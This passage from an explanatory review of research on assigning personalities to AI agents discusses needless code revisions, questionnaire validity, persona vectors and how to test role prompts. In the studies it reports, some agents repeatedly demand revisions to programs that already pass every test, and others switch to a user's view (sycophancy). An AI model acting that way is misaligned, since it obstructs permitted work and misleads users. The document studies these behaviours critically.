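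Features of the page could also override the prompt. When Sarah valued frugality, agents consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less. Agents also took far fewer steps on pages with such badges; GPT-4o, when following a value, averaged 2.6 steps with them and 5.9 without. Only six of the 14 errands had badges, so differences between the errands may explain part of the gap.

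### Traits and moods in a software team

Ding and colleagues measured behaviour and success. For code generation, a planner wrote a plan, an implementer wrote the program, and software ran it on public tests. A reviewer saw the result and either accepted the program or asked for a revision, up to three times. Hidden tests then determined whether the program was correct. For code review, two writers commented on a change to a program, and a supervisor merged their comments and could send them back.

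Every team attempted the same 282 programming problems and 377 reviews. The models were Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, all small and old by the standards of late 2026. In most of the experiment, all three agents in a team had the same profile.

#### More revisions for no gain

Fear and high conscientiousness made reviewers harder to satisfy. The table shows code-generation averages across all four models. A needless revision is one the reviewer requested even though the program already passed every test, including the hidden ones.

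| Profile | Problems with a revision (%) | Problems with a needless revision (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 76.7 | 13.0 | 15,400 |
| Happiness | 58.7 | 4.3 | 12,900 |
| High conscientiousness | 74.8 | 11.3 | 16,100 |
| Low conscientiousness | 58.3 | 5.9 | 12,300 |

Agents assigned fear used about 19% more tokens than those assigned happiness, and agents assigned high conscientiousness used about 31% more than those assigned low. They made more calls to the model and wrote more in each one. Fear and high conscientiousness both raised the revision rate in all four models, so this result is solid. In code review, both again led to more revisions, and disgust led to the most.

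The extra caution did not help, although some caution about a correct program is reasonable because a reviewer can't see the hidden tests. In a regression over all the models, which left out the profiles with neutral traits, high conscientiousness slightly lowered the odds of solving a problem, to 0.92 times the odds with low conscientiousness. Compared with happiness, fear multiplied the odds by 0.84 and anger by 0.79. If a happy team has a 50% chance of solving a problem, these ratios give a fearful team a 46% chance and an angry team 44%. The average loss over all problems is smaller, because many problems are too easy or too hard for a mood to change the result.

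The comparison is with happiness and not with a neutral mood, so it doesn't show that telling agents they are happy helps.

#### The gap between the best and worst profiles

Ding and colleagues put more emphasis on the gap in problems solved between the best and worst of the 54 profiles. That gap ranged from 7.1 to 11.3 percentage points, depending on the model, and they conclude that the choice of profile substantially affects performance.

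A gap of this kind would appear even if all the profiles were equally good, because each would do better on some problems than on others. Ding and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which reduces variation between runs but leaves the luck of which 282 problems they happened to sample. If a profile solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the standard error of its score is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For Mistral, *p* is about 0.30, which gives a standard error of 2.7 points. If errors are independent, the highest of 54 equally good profiles will score on average about 4.5 standard errors above the lowest. Luck alone would produce a gap of 12.3 points, and the actual gap was 11.0. The table shows the same calculation for each model, with *p* set to the midpoint between the best and worst scores.

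| Model | Problems solved, worst → best profile | Gap (points) | Gap expected from luck if errors are independent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12 → 32 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 → 56 | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 → 101 | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 → 124 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The last column overstates the role of luck, because the errors were not independent. All the profiles faced the same problems, and a problem that every team fails can't separate them. Only the problems on which profiles get different results matter. If two equally good profiles typically differ on a share *d* of the problems, the expected gap is:

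4.5 × √(*d* / 2*n*)

With 282 problems, this comes to 6.0 points if *d* is 10% and 8.5 points if *d* is 20%. The paper doesn't give *d*, but the formula also shows how large *d* would have to be for luck alone to explain each gap.

For luck alone to explain the gap, two profiles would have to differ on about 20% of the problems with Qwen2.5 32B, which is plausible, and on about a third with Mistral, which seems high. For Qwen2.5 1.5B the figure is about 14%, which would mean that two profiles that each solved 22 problems had almost no solved problems in common. For Llama it is about 35%, which is impossible, because two profiles that each solved 40 problems can differ on at most 28% of all the problems. Luck could therefore account for the whole gap in the largest model and much of it in the others, but at least in Llama some profiles did change the result.

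#### Does any profile beat the neutral one?

In Llama, the real effect of adding personality traits and moods seems to have been mostly harmful. The profile with neutral traits and a neutral mood performed best of all 54.

On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the neutral profile solved 21 problems, and 38 of the 54 profiles solved more. It could easily rank that low by chance if all the profiles were equally good. Two profiles tied for first with 32 problems. One was fearful and low in all three traits, and the other was disgusted and high in all three. These results seem to give a developer little help in choosing a personality.

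The paper doesn't report the neutral profile's coding score for the two larger models. Instead, it compares their results with a baseline that uses the profile each model named as the best description of its own usual behaviour. Qwen2.5 32B solved 122 problems with this baseline. Only one of the 54 profiles did better, with 124, and none did better in code review. Every condition included a personality description.

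Ding and colleagues have not shown that any profile beats the neutral one on new problems, because they did not test the winning profiles on any. The profile rankings also transferred poorly between models. In code generation, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The two largest models were an exception, with a correlation of 0.50, so some profiles may really work better than others with both.

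Each profile also had only one description per role, so a good or bad score could come from the wording rather than the traits. Luz de Araujo and Roth used paraphrases to control for this. The problem affects the regression less because it averages the effect of each trait and mood over many descriptions.

#### Mixed teams

Ding and colleagues also tested teams whose agents had different profiles. For each model and task, they took the three best shared profiles and tried every way of assigning them to the three roles. Excluding the three teams in which every agent had the same profile leaves 3³ − 3 = 24 mixed teams, which brings the total to 78 configurations.

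The best mixed team beat the best shared profile in six of the eight combinations of model and task, but in code generation it led by one problem on Llama and by three each on Mistral and Qwen2.5 32B. The best of 24 equally good teams scores on average about two standard errors above their mean, so leads this small are not evidence that mixing helps. The mixed teams also attempted the same problems that Ding and colleagues had used to pick their profiles.

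On Qwen2.5 32B, a team with the best profile in all three roles solved 124 problems. One of the worst mixed teams differed only in its planner, which had another of the top three profiles. It solved 103, nearly as few as the team with the worst of the 54 shared profiles. Either the profiles interact unpredictably, or their scores are a poor measure of their quality.

### A trait that did raise the score

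Curiosity helped in one experiment, but the trait was not in a prompt. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Dynamics*, studied agents in text adventures, games in which the player types commands such as "open window". Their agent learned by trial and error to estimate a value *Q* for each possible action. A separate classifier, trained on descriptions of personality, then judged whether the action expressed a trait strongly (1), not at all (0) or in reverse (−1). The agent used the adjusted value:

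*Q*′ = *Q* + *γC*

*C* is the classifier's output and *γ* is the strength of the trait. The agent favours actions that express the trait when *γ* is positive and avoids them when it is negative. Lim and colleagues tested high and low levels of the Big Five and of the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy.

In the 15 games where agents regularly scored, they averaged 6.5 points with high openness, 5.6 with no personality and 4.4 with low openness. High openness raised the score in 12 games and lowered it in one. The difference between high openness and no personality has a *p*-value of 0.002, which remains significant after correction for the 16 settings tested. High psychopathy also seemed to help a little, at 6.0 points, but that result is not significant after the same correction.

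Exploration fairly clearly explains the gain. These games award points for finding places and using what is there, and agents with high openness went further. In *Zork I*, they averaged 1.20 visits to places far from the start, compared with 0.83 for agents without a personality. Lim and colleagues had in effect added a reward for exploring to games that already reward it. A sentence such as "You are curious" doesn't adjust the value of every action in this way, and the database agent has no reason to explore tables outside its job.

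### When to state the behaviour instead

If developers know what a trait should make the agent do, they should write that in the prompt. "Be conscientious" doesn't specify when a reviewer should stop, and Ding and colleagues' conscientious reviewers often asked for changes to correct programs. "Run the tests before submitting, and request a revision only if you can name an input that fails" requires the same care but limits when the reviewer can request changes. Software can check whether the agent followed this rule, as it can with the rule that replaced the database agent's conscientiousness. None of these studies compared a trait with an equivalent rule, so they don't show whether the rule makes an agent succeed more often.

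The same translation works for other traits. A developer who wants a curious research agent can write "Read at least five sources before you answer, including one that disagrees with the others." The database agent's original description said that it would never lose its patience. The developer probably wanted a limit on retries, such as "If a search fails three times, stop and list it under *open_questions*."

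A trait makes more sense when the character is part of the product, as in fiction or a game, or when the agent has to imitate a particular kind of user. It can also guide choices the developer didn't foresee, since current models often apply a trait even when the task doesn't mention it. But even the best model in AgentPersonaBench failed about one task in seven, so anything that must happen every time needs a rule, preferably enforced by software.

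## What a personality test of an agent measures

A personality test of an agent measures how a language model answers a questionnaire under a particular prompt. The answers are often consistent and change readily when a developer assigns a different personality, but they poorly predict what the agent will do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how 25 models described their behaviour with how people rated it, and found an average correlation of only 0.09.

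Psychologists have standard ways to check whether a test measures anything. Researchers who apply these checks to personality tests of language models get conflicting results, partly because they disagree about what counts as the respondent.

### Building and checking a test

A trait questionnaire consists of short statements, called items, such as "I am the life of the party." The respondent rates each one, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score for a trait is the average rating of its items. Two widely used tests of the Big Five traits are the Big Five Inventory (BFI), with 44 items, and the IPIP-NEO, with 300. A test needs several items per trait because any one of them can mislead, as when a talkative person hates parties.

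Reliability is how consistent the results are. Researchers usually measure consistency between items with Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items:

α = (*k* / (*k* − 1)) × (1 − *S* / *T*)

Here *S* is the sum of the variances of the items, and *T* is the variance of the total score. Variance measures how much the respondents' scores differ. If the items are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the total, so *S* equals *T* and alpha is 0. If the items rise and fall together, *T* is much larger than *S* and alpha approaches 1.

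If four items each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the sum of the item variances, *S*, is 4. The variance of the total score, *T*, also includes the covariance of each of the six pairs twice, so *T* = 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10. Alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.8. Researchers commonly accept 0.7 or more.

A high alpha shows that answers to the items are correlated, but not why. Four rewordings of one statement would give an alpha close to 1 even if the statement had nothing to do with the trait. Validity, the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, needs separate checks.

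| Check | Requirement | Example for an extraversion test |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent validity | Strong correlation with other tests of the same trait | Two extraversion tests put people in much the same order |
| Discriminant validity | Weaker correlation with tests of other traits | The score does not mostly follow agreeableness |
| Criterion validity | Correlation with outcomes that the trait should affect | People with high scores speak more in meetings |
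| Measurement invariance | The same relation between trait and answers in both populations | Equally outgoing people in Boston and San Francisco answer alike |

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, define measurement invariance as:

*F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*)

The condition is that respondents with the same level of the trait, *w*, have the same probability distribution, *F*, of answers, *x*, whatever their group, *v*. A language model could easily break this condition. Whether a person agrees with "I feel comfortable around people" depends largely on how shy they are, but a model might agree because its developers trained it to be courteous.

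### A model that agrees with everything

Many tests include reverse-worded items, such as "I am introverted" on an extraversion scale. The scorer flips these answers by subtracting them from 6.

Suppose a model answers 4, "agree", to every statement. On an extraversion scale with eight ordinary items and two reverse-scored ones, its answers count as eight 4s and two 2s, so it averages 3.6 and looks mildly extraverted. On an introversion scale built the same way, it would also score 3.6 and look mildly introverted. With equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-scored items, it would score exactly 3 and look like an average person. The problem is visible only when its answers to the two kinds of item are compared, because they contradict each other.

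Sühr and colleagues measured this contradiction on a 50-item Big Five test by subtracting the average flipped score on the reversed items from the average score on the ordinary ones. A consistent respondent gets about 0, and the model in the example would get 2. About a million people who had taken the test online averaged close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, which fewer than one person in 200 would reach. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, but this result wasn't statistically significant.

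The same tendency to agree can inflate Cronbach's alpha. If some prompts make a model agree more readily than others, scores on all the items that aren't reverse-scored rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, whatever the items are about.

### Who is the respondent?

Cronbach's alpha depends on differences between respondents. In a study of people, each person is a respondent, but in a study of a language model, the respondent could be the model, the model under one particular prompt, or a population of characters the model can play. Developers deploy a model under one prompt, but most studies test one of the other two.

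Treating the model as a single respondent leaves almost no variation to analyse. Sühr and colleagues found that without personas the answers varied too little for a factor analysis (a search for groups of items that go together), even at higher temperatures. If a model gives identical answers every time, it is perfectly repeatable, but alpha is undefined because *S* and *T* are both 0.

Researchers therefore have to create the variation. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) puts one of 50 short biographies before each test item. One begins "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli." The paper combines the biographies with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which gives 1,250 prompt variations. Each variation stands for one simulated person, who takes all the tests.

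For example, suppose a model's answers to four items vary only through random noise, with a variance of 1 each. *S* and *T* are both 4, and alpha is 0. If half the prompts then assign an outgoing character, which raises every answer by one point, and the other half assign a shy character, which lowers every answer by one point, each item's variance rises to 2 and each pair of items has a covariance of 1. *S* is then 8, *T* is 8 + 12 = 20, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 8/20) = 0.8.

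The test has gone from useless to good, although the model and the items are the same. The alpha of 0.8 correctly measures how well the test distinguishes the characters, but it is not evidence that the model has a personality of its own or that any one agent built on it is extraverted.

The biographies in Serapio-García and colleagues' study are subtler than this. They mention hobbies and family rather than traits, so the model had to infer how such a person would answer. It also received each item separately, so it couldn't copy its earlier answers. Consistent answers under these conditions show a real ability, but only the ability to keep a character coherent.

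### The case for measurement

Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 tests of related qualities, such as aggression and creativity. Each model produced 523,750 answers. The base models, which had learned only to continue text, failed. Larger models with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) did much better.

The table's first column of figures is the average correlation between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait. The second is how far this exceeds the average correlation between different traits, ignoring plus and minus signs. Serapio-García and colleagues required this difference to be at least 0.40.

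| Model | Same trait, two tests | Margin over other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The two tests clearly agree in the better models, but the traits are not very distinct. Subtracting the margin gives an average correlation of 0.42 between different traits for GPT-4o and 0.56 for GPT-3.5.

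The evidence for criterion validity has a larger gap, because all 11 criteria were also questionnaires. In the bigger instruction-tuned models, characters with high agreeableness scored low on aggression, and openness correlated with creativity, much as in people. But a model that has learned from its training text that kind people are rarely aggressive can reproduce this pattern without acting kindly in any task. Serapio-García and colleagues also report that personalities set by a prompt carried over into social media posts the models wrote, which is better evidence, at least for an agent whose job is to write.

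*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) also reported acceptable validity, although it did not test personality. In the study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 each completed a 13-item questionnaire 500 times. The questionnaire covered whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent will keep buying from Amazon.

GPT-4o's alphas were 0.91 to 0.96, higher than the 0.83 to 0.86 for 248 people who took the same test, while Llama 2's fell as low as 0.41. To create variation, Li and colleagues began each run with a random item and a random answer, then asked the remaining questions with all the earlier answers in view. If the first answer happened to be a 7 for usefulness, that could lead the model to answer the next usefulness item favourably. The high alphas could therefore come from the models staying consistent with a random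 number.

Li and colleagues also conclude that the models matched the human pattern, because usefulness and ease of use both predicted the intention to buy. But for people, ease of use had about three times the weight of usefulness (0.65 and 0.22). In all four models, usefulness had more weight than ease of use (0.46 and 0.30 in GPT-4o).

### The case against

Sühr and colleagues tested measurement invariance with the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the BFI. In human samples, its items form five groups that match the Big Five. They collected 100 completed questionnaires from each of three models in each of several set-ups, with personas or with a random first answer. The items did not form the five groups for any model in any set-up.

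Traits therefore relate to answers differently in these models than in people, and a score of 4 does not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. A hundred questionnaires is a small sample for 60 items, so chance may have made the groups somewhat less distinct. But the finding fits the table above. Two extraversion tests can agree closely even when extraversion is hard to separate from the other traits, and GPT-3.5, which both studies tested, fell well short of the required margin.

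Rewriting the items may not solve the problem. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Zierahn and colleagues in which tests adapted for language models had suitable items but still did not produce the five factors. The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) goes further and calls it an "ontological error" to treat a model's results on human tests as evidence of human-like traits.

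*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, October 2025) reports a more practical test. The researchers gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, treating each model as one individual. They changed the wording or layout and counted how many answers stayed the same. They did this instead of calculating alpha because they saw no clear way to define a sample of individuals.

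When items were rephrased, most models answered about as consistently as people did. Reversing the order of the answer options changed their answers far more. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism test, and Qwen2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism test.

Scores on the different questionnaires were related as theory predicts. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. Jung and colleagues then gave the models related practical tasks, which were to write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise people on moral dilemmas. Test scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet it filled women's reference letters with words about warmth, which can count against a candidate.

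Each subject had only one practical task, and another task might give a different result. Still, these tests passed the check on related questionnaires and failed the check on behaviour, so checking a test against related questionnaires can't replace checking it against behaviour.

### *The Personality Illusion*

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, made the same kind of comparison for personality and also tested what happens when a developer assigns a trait. They began with six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control in pursuit of goals) 27 times, under three system prompts and three temperatures.

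The instruction-tuned versions' self-reports were stable and sensible by the usual standards. They showed higher openness and agreeableness and lower neuroticism, and the answers varied significantly less on five of the six traits. The traits also correlated much as they do in people, with self-regulation rising with conscientiousness and falling with neuroticism.

Han and colleagues then tested 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on what they describe as five behavioural tasks, two of which come from the same set of factual questions.

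| Behaviour | What the model did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earn points and bad ones lose them | Willingness to turn over more cards |
| Stereotyping | Matched words such as "good" and "bad" with terms for two social groups | Strength of the preference for one group |
| Epistemic honesty | Answered factual questions, half with invented details, and gave its confidence | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
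| Self-reflective honesty | Reviewed its answers and gave its confidence again | Gap between the two confidence ratings |
| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion | Whether it switched to the user's view |

Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3-235B was the only model clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

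These weak links are partly to be expected. Part of the analysis covers one model at a time, so the only differences come from the system prompt, the temperature and chance. The more stable a model's self-reports are, the less variation there is to relate to its behaviour. In people, too, a broad trait predicts single behaviours poorly, with correlations rarely above 0.20.

#### Assigning a persona

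The last experiment avoids the first of these problems because Han and colleagues changed the trait deliberately. They gave the models an agreeable persona and measured sycophancy, then gave them a self-regulated persona and measured risk-taking. They wrote each persona in three ways.

They tried to infer from the results whether the prompt had included a persona. The questionnaire made this easy. In one version of the agreeable persona, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (a regression coefficient of 3.95). The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03). One of the other versions had a significant but small effect on sycophancy. Risk-taking did not reliably indicate the self-regulated persona under any wording.

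In the self-reports, the self-regulated persona raised conscientiousness scores more than self-regulation scores, and it lowered scores for agreeableness and openness. A developer who assigns one trait may therefore also change the agent's questionnaire scores for other traits.

The experiment measured only two behaviours, too few to show that personas never affect what a model does. In work by Besta and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues, trait prompts changed how agents played games and how often reviewers asked for revisions. But a developer can't infer such a change from a questionnaire, because scores changed a great deal in the experiment while behaviour hardly changed.

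### Would better questions help?

The Big Five may be too broad. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, compared them with questions about specific intentions, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in the card game. Eleven models answered the questions and then did the task in the same conversation.

The specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, with correlations of 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. The best correlations for a Big Five trait on these tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. Only three of the 88 Big Five results were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about four. On stereotyping, the correlation for the specific questions was −0.59, meaning that models that scored higher on intending to avoid bias gave more stereotyped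 answers.

However, the questionnaire was still in the context when the model started the task, so it could have influenced what the model did. When Kocielnik and colleagues used separate conversations, the link between self-reports and behaviour collapsed for sycophancy and partly survived for stereotyping and honesty. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those self-reports. A working agent normally has no completed questionnaire in its context, so the test with separate conversations is more relevant.

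Contreras tried another remedy, a questionnaire about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered the 300 items 30 times. A hundred of the items formed five internally consistent groups (each with an alpha of at least 0.93), which Contreras called responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

The models also answered ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses. The result was clearest for guardedness. People and a panel of language models largely agreed about which models were guarded (a correlation of 0.63), but the models' own scores had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings. Self-reports matched the human ratings best on verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, but even there they barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

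With only 25 models, the figure for any single trait is uncertain. The average of 0.09 has a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out a moderately good match overall. The tests' use of human traits therefore doesn't fully explain the problem.

Using another language model to confirm the self-reports could hide the problem. On responsiveness, the models' self-reported scores correlated at 0.53 with the language-model panel's ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings of the same behaviour. Contreras regards this difference as suggestive because it comes from one uncorrected test, but it is a good reason to include human raters.

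### The circular check

A developer who tells an agent that it is introverted may want to confirm that the instruction worked. To make such a check, Besta and colleagues used the 16Personalities website's 60-item test, which gives scores on the four Myers-Briggs preferences. For each of the 16 types, GPT-4o mini answered every item five times with the personality prompt still in place. The prompt for each question also contained four examples that matched the intended type, one for each preference.

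The scores separated clearly on three of the four preferences and less well on sensing versus intuition. Besta and colleagues conclude that their prompts reliably give agents the intended traits.

The result is close to guaranteed because the prompt names or describes a type, the test items paraphrase that type, and the examples demonstrate how it answers. It is like telling the database agent that it is Maria from Lisbon and then asking where it grew up. If it replies "Lisbon", the developer knows that the model used the prompt. A failure would also be useful, because it would show that the prompt was missing or that the model did not use it. The weaker result for sensing and intuition is informative in this way. But success is no evidence that the agent will act like an introvert when it has to decide whether to contact a customer.

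Other studies are circular in the same way, though less so. Serapio-García and colleagues set traits at nine levels with adjectives such as "cooperative", and one of their test items reads "I value cooperation over competition". *MindShift* (2025) judges a clinical personality test valid for language models partly because prompts meant to raise or lower a trait move the score in the expected direction.

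*FATE-5* (2026) partly avoids the circularity by training models with one set of questionnaires, evaluating them with another and also examining their dialogue. Using a second set keeps a model from doing well by memorising items, but it still only tests whether the model describes itself consistently, so the dialogue is the more useful addition.

### Behaviour, user ratings and activations

Measuring an agent's behaviour directly avoids having to infer it from questionnaire answers. If a developer wants a cautious agent, software can count how often it asks before making an irreversible change. But a count covers only the situation tested, and an agent that plays a card game cautiously may still delete records carelessly. Someone also has to decide that the count represents caution, and that judgement is as open to challenge as the choice of questionnaire items.

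User ratings suit an agent that talks to people. Dregger and colleagues' Artificial Personality Model combines some human traits with qualities specific to machines. They tested it in three experiments, in which a total of 395 people used or watched chatbots that recommended films, handled a package return or helped identify fraudulent emails.

Extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension, although designers often try to give it to chatbots. Agreeableness, humour, service orientation and artificiality (how robotic and monotonous the chatbot seems) appeared in both experiments that produced a usable structure. An unexpected dimension of manipulation and control, which the researchers named Machiavellianism, also appeared in both. The package experiment had only 88 participants and produced no stable structure.

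User ratings can show a real difference between prompts. The film chatbot with an aggressive sense of humour scored 4.00 out of 5 for aggressive humour, compared with 1.88 for the same model without a personality prompt. Users were also less satisfied with the aggressive chatbot, rating it 2.77 compared with 3.68. These ratings are less circular than a self-report because the participants judged the conversation, not the prompt.

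In the email experiment, people also rated the chatbots on a short version of the BFI-2. Its alphas were only 0.25 to 0.53, compared with 0.74 to 0.93 for the new questionnaire's main scales. Dregger and colleagues take this as evidence that human personality tests don't suit chatbots. However, the comparison favours their own questionnaire because they had used the same data to remove items that fit poorly. The chatbots also differed mainly in artificiality, so they may have varied little in extraversion, and low variation lowers alpha.

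Users can rate only what they can see. One item in the new questionnaire is "performs unauthorised actions outside of its actual task". A person chatting with a system about films can't know whether it does this. For the database agent, the log of tool calls is much better evidence than users' ratings.

The third alternative looks inside the model. Anthropic's persona vectors use activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method can start from a description of the trait in ordinary words. Researchers produce one group of responses with the trait and one without it, average the activations in each group and subtract:

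*v* = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without the trait

The result, *v*, is a direction in the model's activation space. Software can measure the trait during a task by checking how far the activations point in that direction. Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and combined them to control several traits at once.

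A persona vector does not depend on the model's description of itself, but it still needs validation. The subtraction captures every difference between the two groups of responses, so if the sycophantic ones are also longer, the vector may partly measure length. Researchers have to show that a high reading predicts sycophancy in tasks they did not use to build the vector. They also need access to the model's activations, which suppliers of closed models do not normally provide.

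### What a trait label can mean

A developer who calls an agent "conscientious" can legitimately mean that they told it to be conscientious in the prompt, that users rated it conscientious after working with it, or that it generally behaves conscientiously. The third meaning is the most useful to someone who has to rely on the agent.

For the database agent, the label might stand for a statement such as "In 96 of 100 test runs, the agent reread the record before changing it, compared with 71 of 100 without the trait in its prompt." The figures are invented, but the statement includes the behaviour, number of trials and baseline that the label needs. The developer should also record the model version, the full prompt and the tools, since changing any of them could change the counts.

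None of these senses requires the agent to have a lasting inner disposition like a person's, and questionnaire scores do not show that it has one. The label also shouldn't extend to untested behaviour. For example, an agent that carefully rereads addresses may still merge the records of two customers who share only a surname.

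## Testing a role description before relying on it

A developer can test whether a role description helps by running the same tasks with and without it and counting the tasks whose outcome changes. If a fifth of outcomes change, reliably detecting a net gain of three percentage points takes about 1,740 tasks. A test with 100 tasks can reliably detect only a net gain or loss of at least about 12.5 points.

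Suppose the database agent is failing to catch duplicates, and a colleague wants to put "You are an expert database engineer with twenty years of experience" back into the revised description. The same procedure would work for any other clause.

### State the intended change

The developer first writes down what the role description should change, in terms specific enough to measure, such as "finds more duplicates" rather than "better at databases." The developer then plants duplicates in a copy of the database. The agent passes a task if it proposes every correct merge and no wrong one.

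The developer also decides how large a gain would justify keeping the sentence. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Stephanie Jarmak advises writing this threshold down before the results arrive, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, followed the same rule. A gain of three points might be enough for one short sentence, while a profile of several thousand tokens should have to produce a larger one.

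The software that marks the answers needs checking too. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested five OpenAI models on 164 programming problems under 27 prompts. One model, o3-mini, passed 59.8% of the problems with the bare prompt and 77 to 92% when the prompt added a format, a persona or urgent language. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's hidden reasoning. But the marking software had to find the code in each answer, and the same pattern could appear if it often missed the code in answers to the bare prompt. A developer who didn't read some of the failed answers might mistake such a marking error for a benefit of the persona.

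### Measure likely harm as well

A role can help the agent find duplicates and still make it worse in other ways, so the developer also records:

- **Accuracy:** wrong merges, counted separately from missed ones.
- **Instruction following:** missing JSON fields, reasons longer than one sentence, and merges attempted without `propose_change`.
- **Unsupported claims:** record numbers or reasons that don't match the log.
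- **Tool errors:** failed calls, faulty calls repeated unchanged, and searches with the wrong terms.
- **Cost:** tokens, time, and runs that hit a limit.

Figures and names are a good place to start when checking for unsupported claims. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji and colleagues sorted 321 cases in which a model with a role made such claims. About a third involved statistics, and a quarter involved named people, institutions or similar details. People agreed only moderately with the judging model on this measure, so a person should read a sample.

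The developer sets the largest acceptable loss for each measure in advance. A loss that is not statistically significant may still be too large to accept.

### Choose the conditions to compare

Each condition rules out a different explanation for a gain.

| Condition | Prompt for the database agent | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No role | The request, the tools and the required output fields | The agent does as well without any role description |
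| Functional role alone | The revised description | The job description produces the gain |
| Neutral text | The revised description plus "This system holds the names and addresses of the firm's customers." | Any extra sentence would help |
| Irrelevant persona | The revised description plus "You are an expert landscape gardener with twenty years of experience." | Any persona would help |
| Full description | The revised description plus the database engineer sentence | – |
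| Paraphrases | The full description with that sentence reworded in several ways | The gain depends on one wording |

The developer can first compare the full description with the functional role alone, since that comparison decides whether to restore the sentence, and add the other prompts only if the sentence seems to help. With three paraphrases there are eight prompts, so 100 tasks with three runs each would take 2,400 runs, while the first comparison takes 600.

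The no-role prompt must still contain everything the agent needs to attempt the task, including any feedback from tools. It should also contain no hints of the role. Ji and colleagues removed tasks from their test when the no-role version still contained such hints.

Neutral text is harder to write than it looks. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a study of how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, replaced those replies with a short neutral text, and then with the same text repeated to the original length. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of length from the effect of content. *PsyAgent* (2026) compared a personality profile with text from a mismatched profile of almost the same length (513.9 tokens against 514.3). The mismatched text may have given the model contradictory cues, which could explain any difference in the results.

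Testing paraphrases matters because small changes in wording can have large effects. Jarmak cites a study of 53 tasks in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved accuracy by a median of 7.5 points. If the expert sentence helps in only one of four wordings, the improvement probably depends on that particular wording.

Each of these conditions should include the rest of the prompt the agent will use in practice. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, personas changed the average pass rate of the four standard models by at most 1.7 points. But on GPT-4o-mini, a prompt that combined JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency scored 73.2%, below the 85.4% predicted by adding up their separate effects. They conclude that individually harmless clauses can do harm when combined.

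This example is weaker than it seems. The bare prompt scored 73.8%, so combining the clauses mainly lost the gains they had produced separately. The prediction also adds three differences from the same baseline, so if bad luck lowered the baseline by one point, the prediction would be two points too high. Testing the complete prompt is still good advice, because the agent will run with that prompt.

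### Count the tasks that changed

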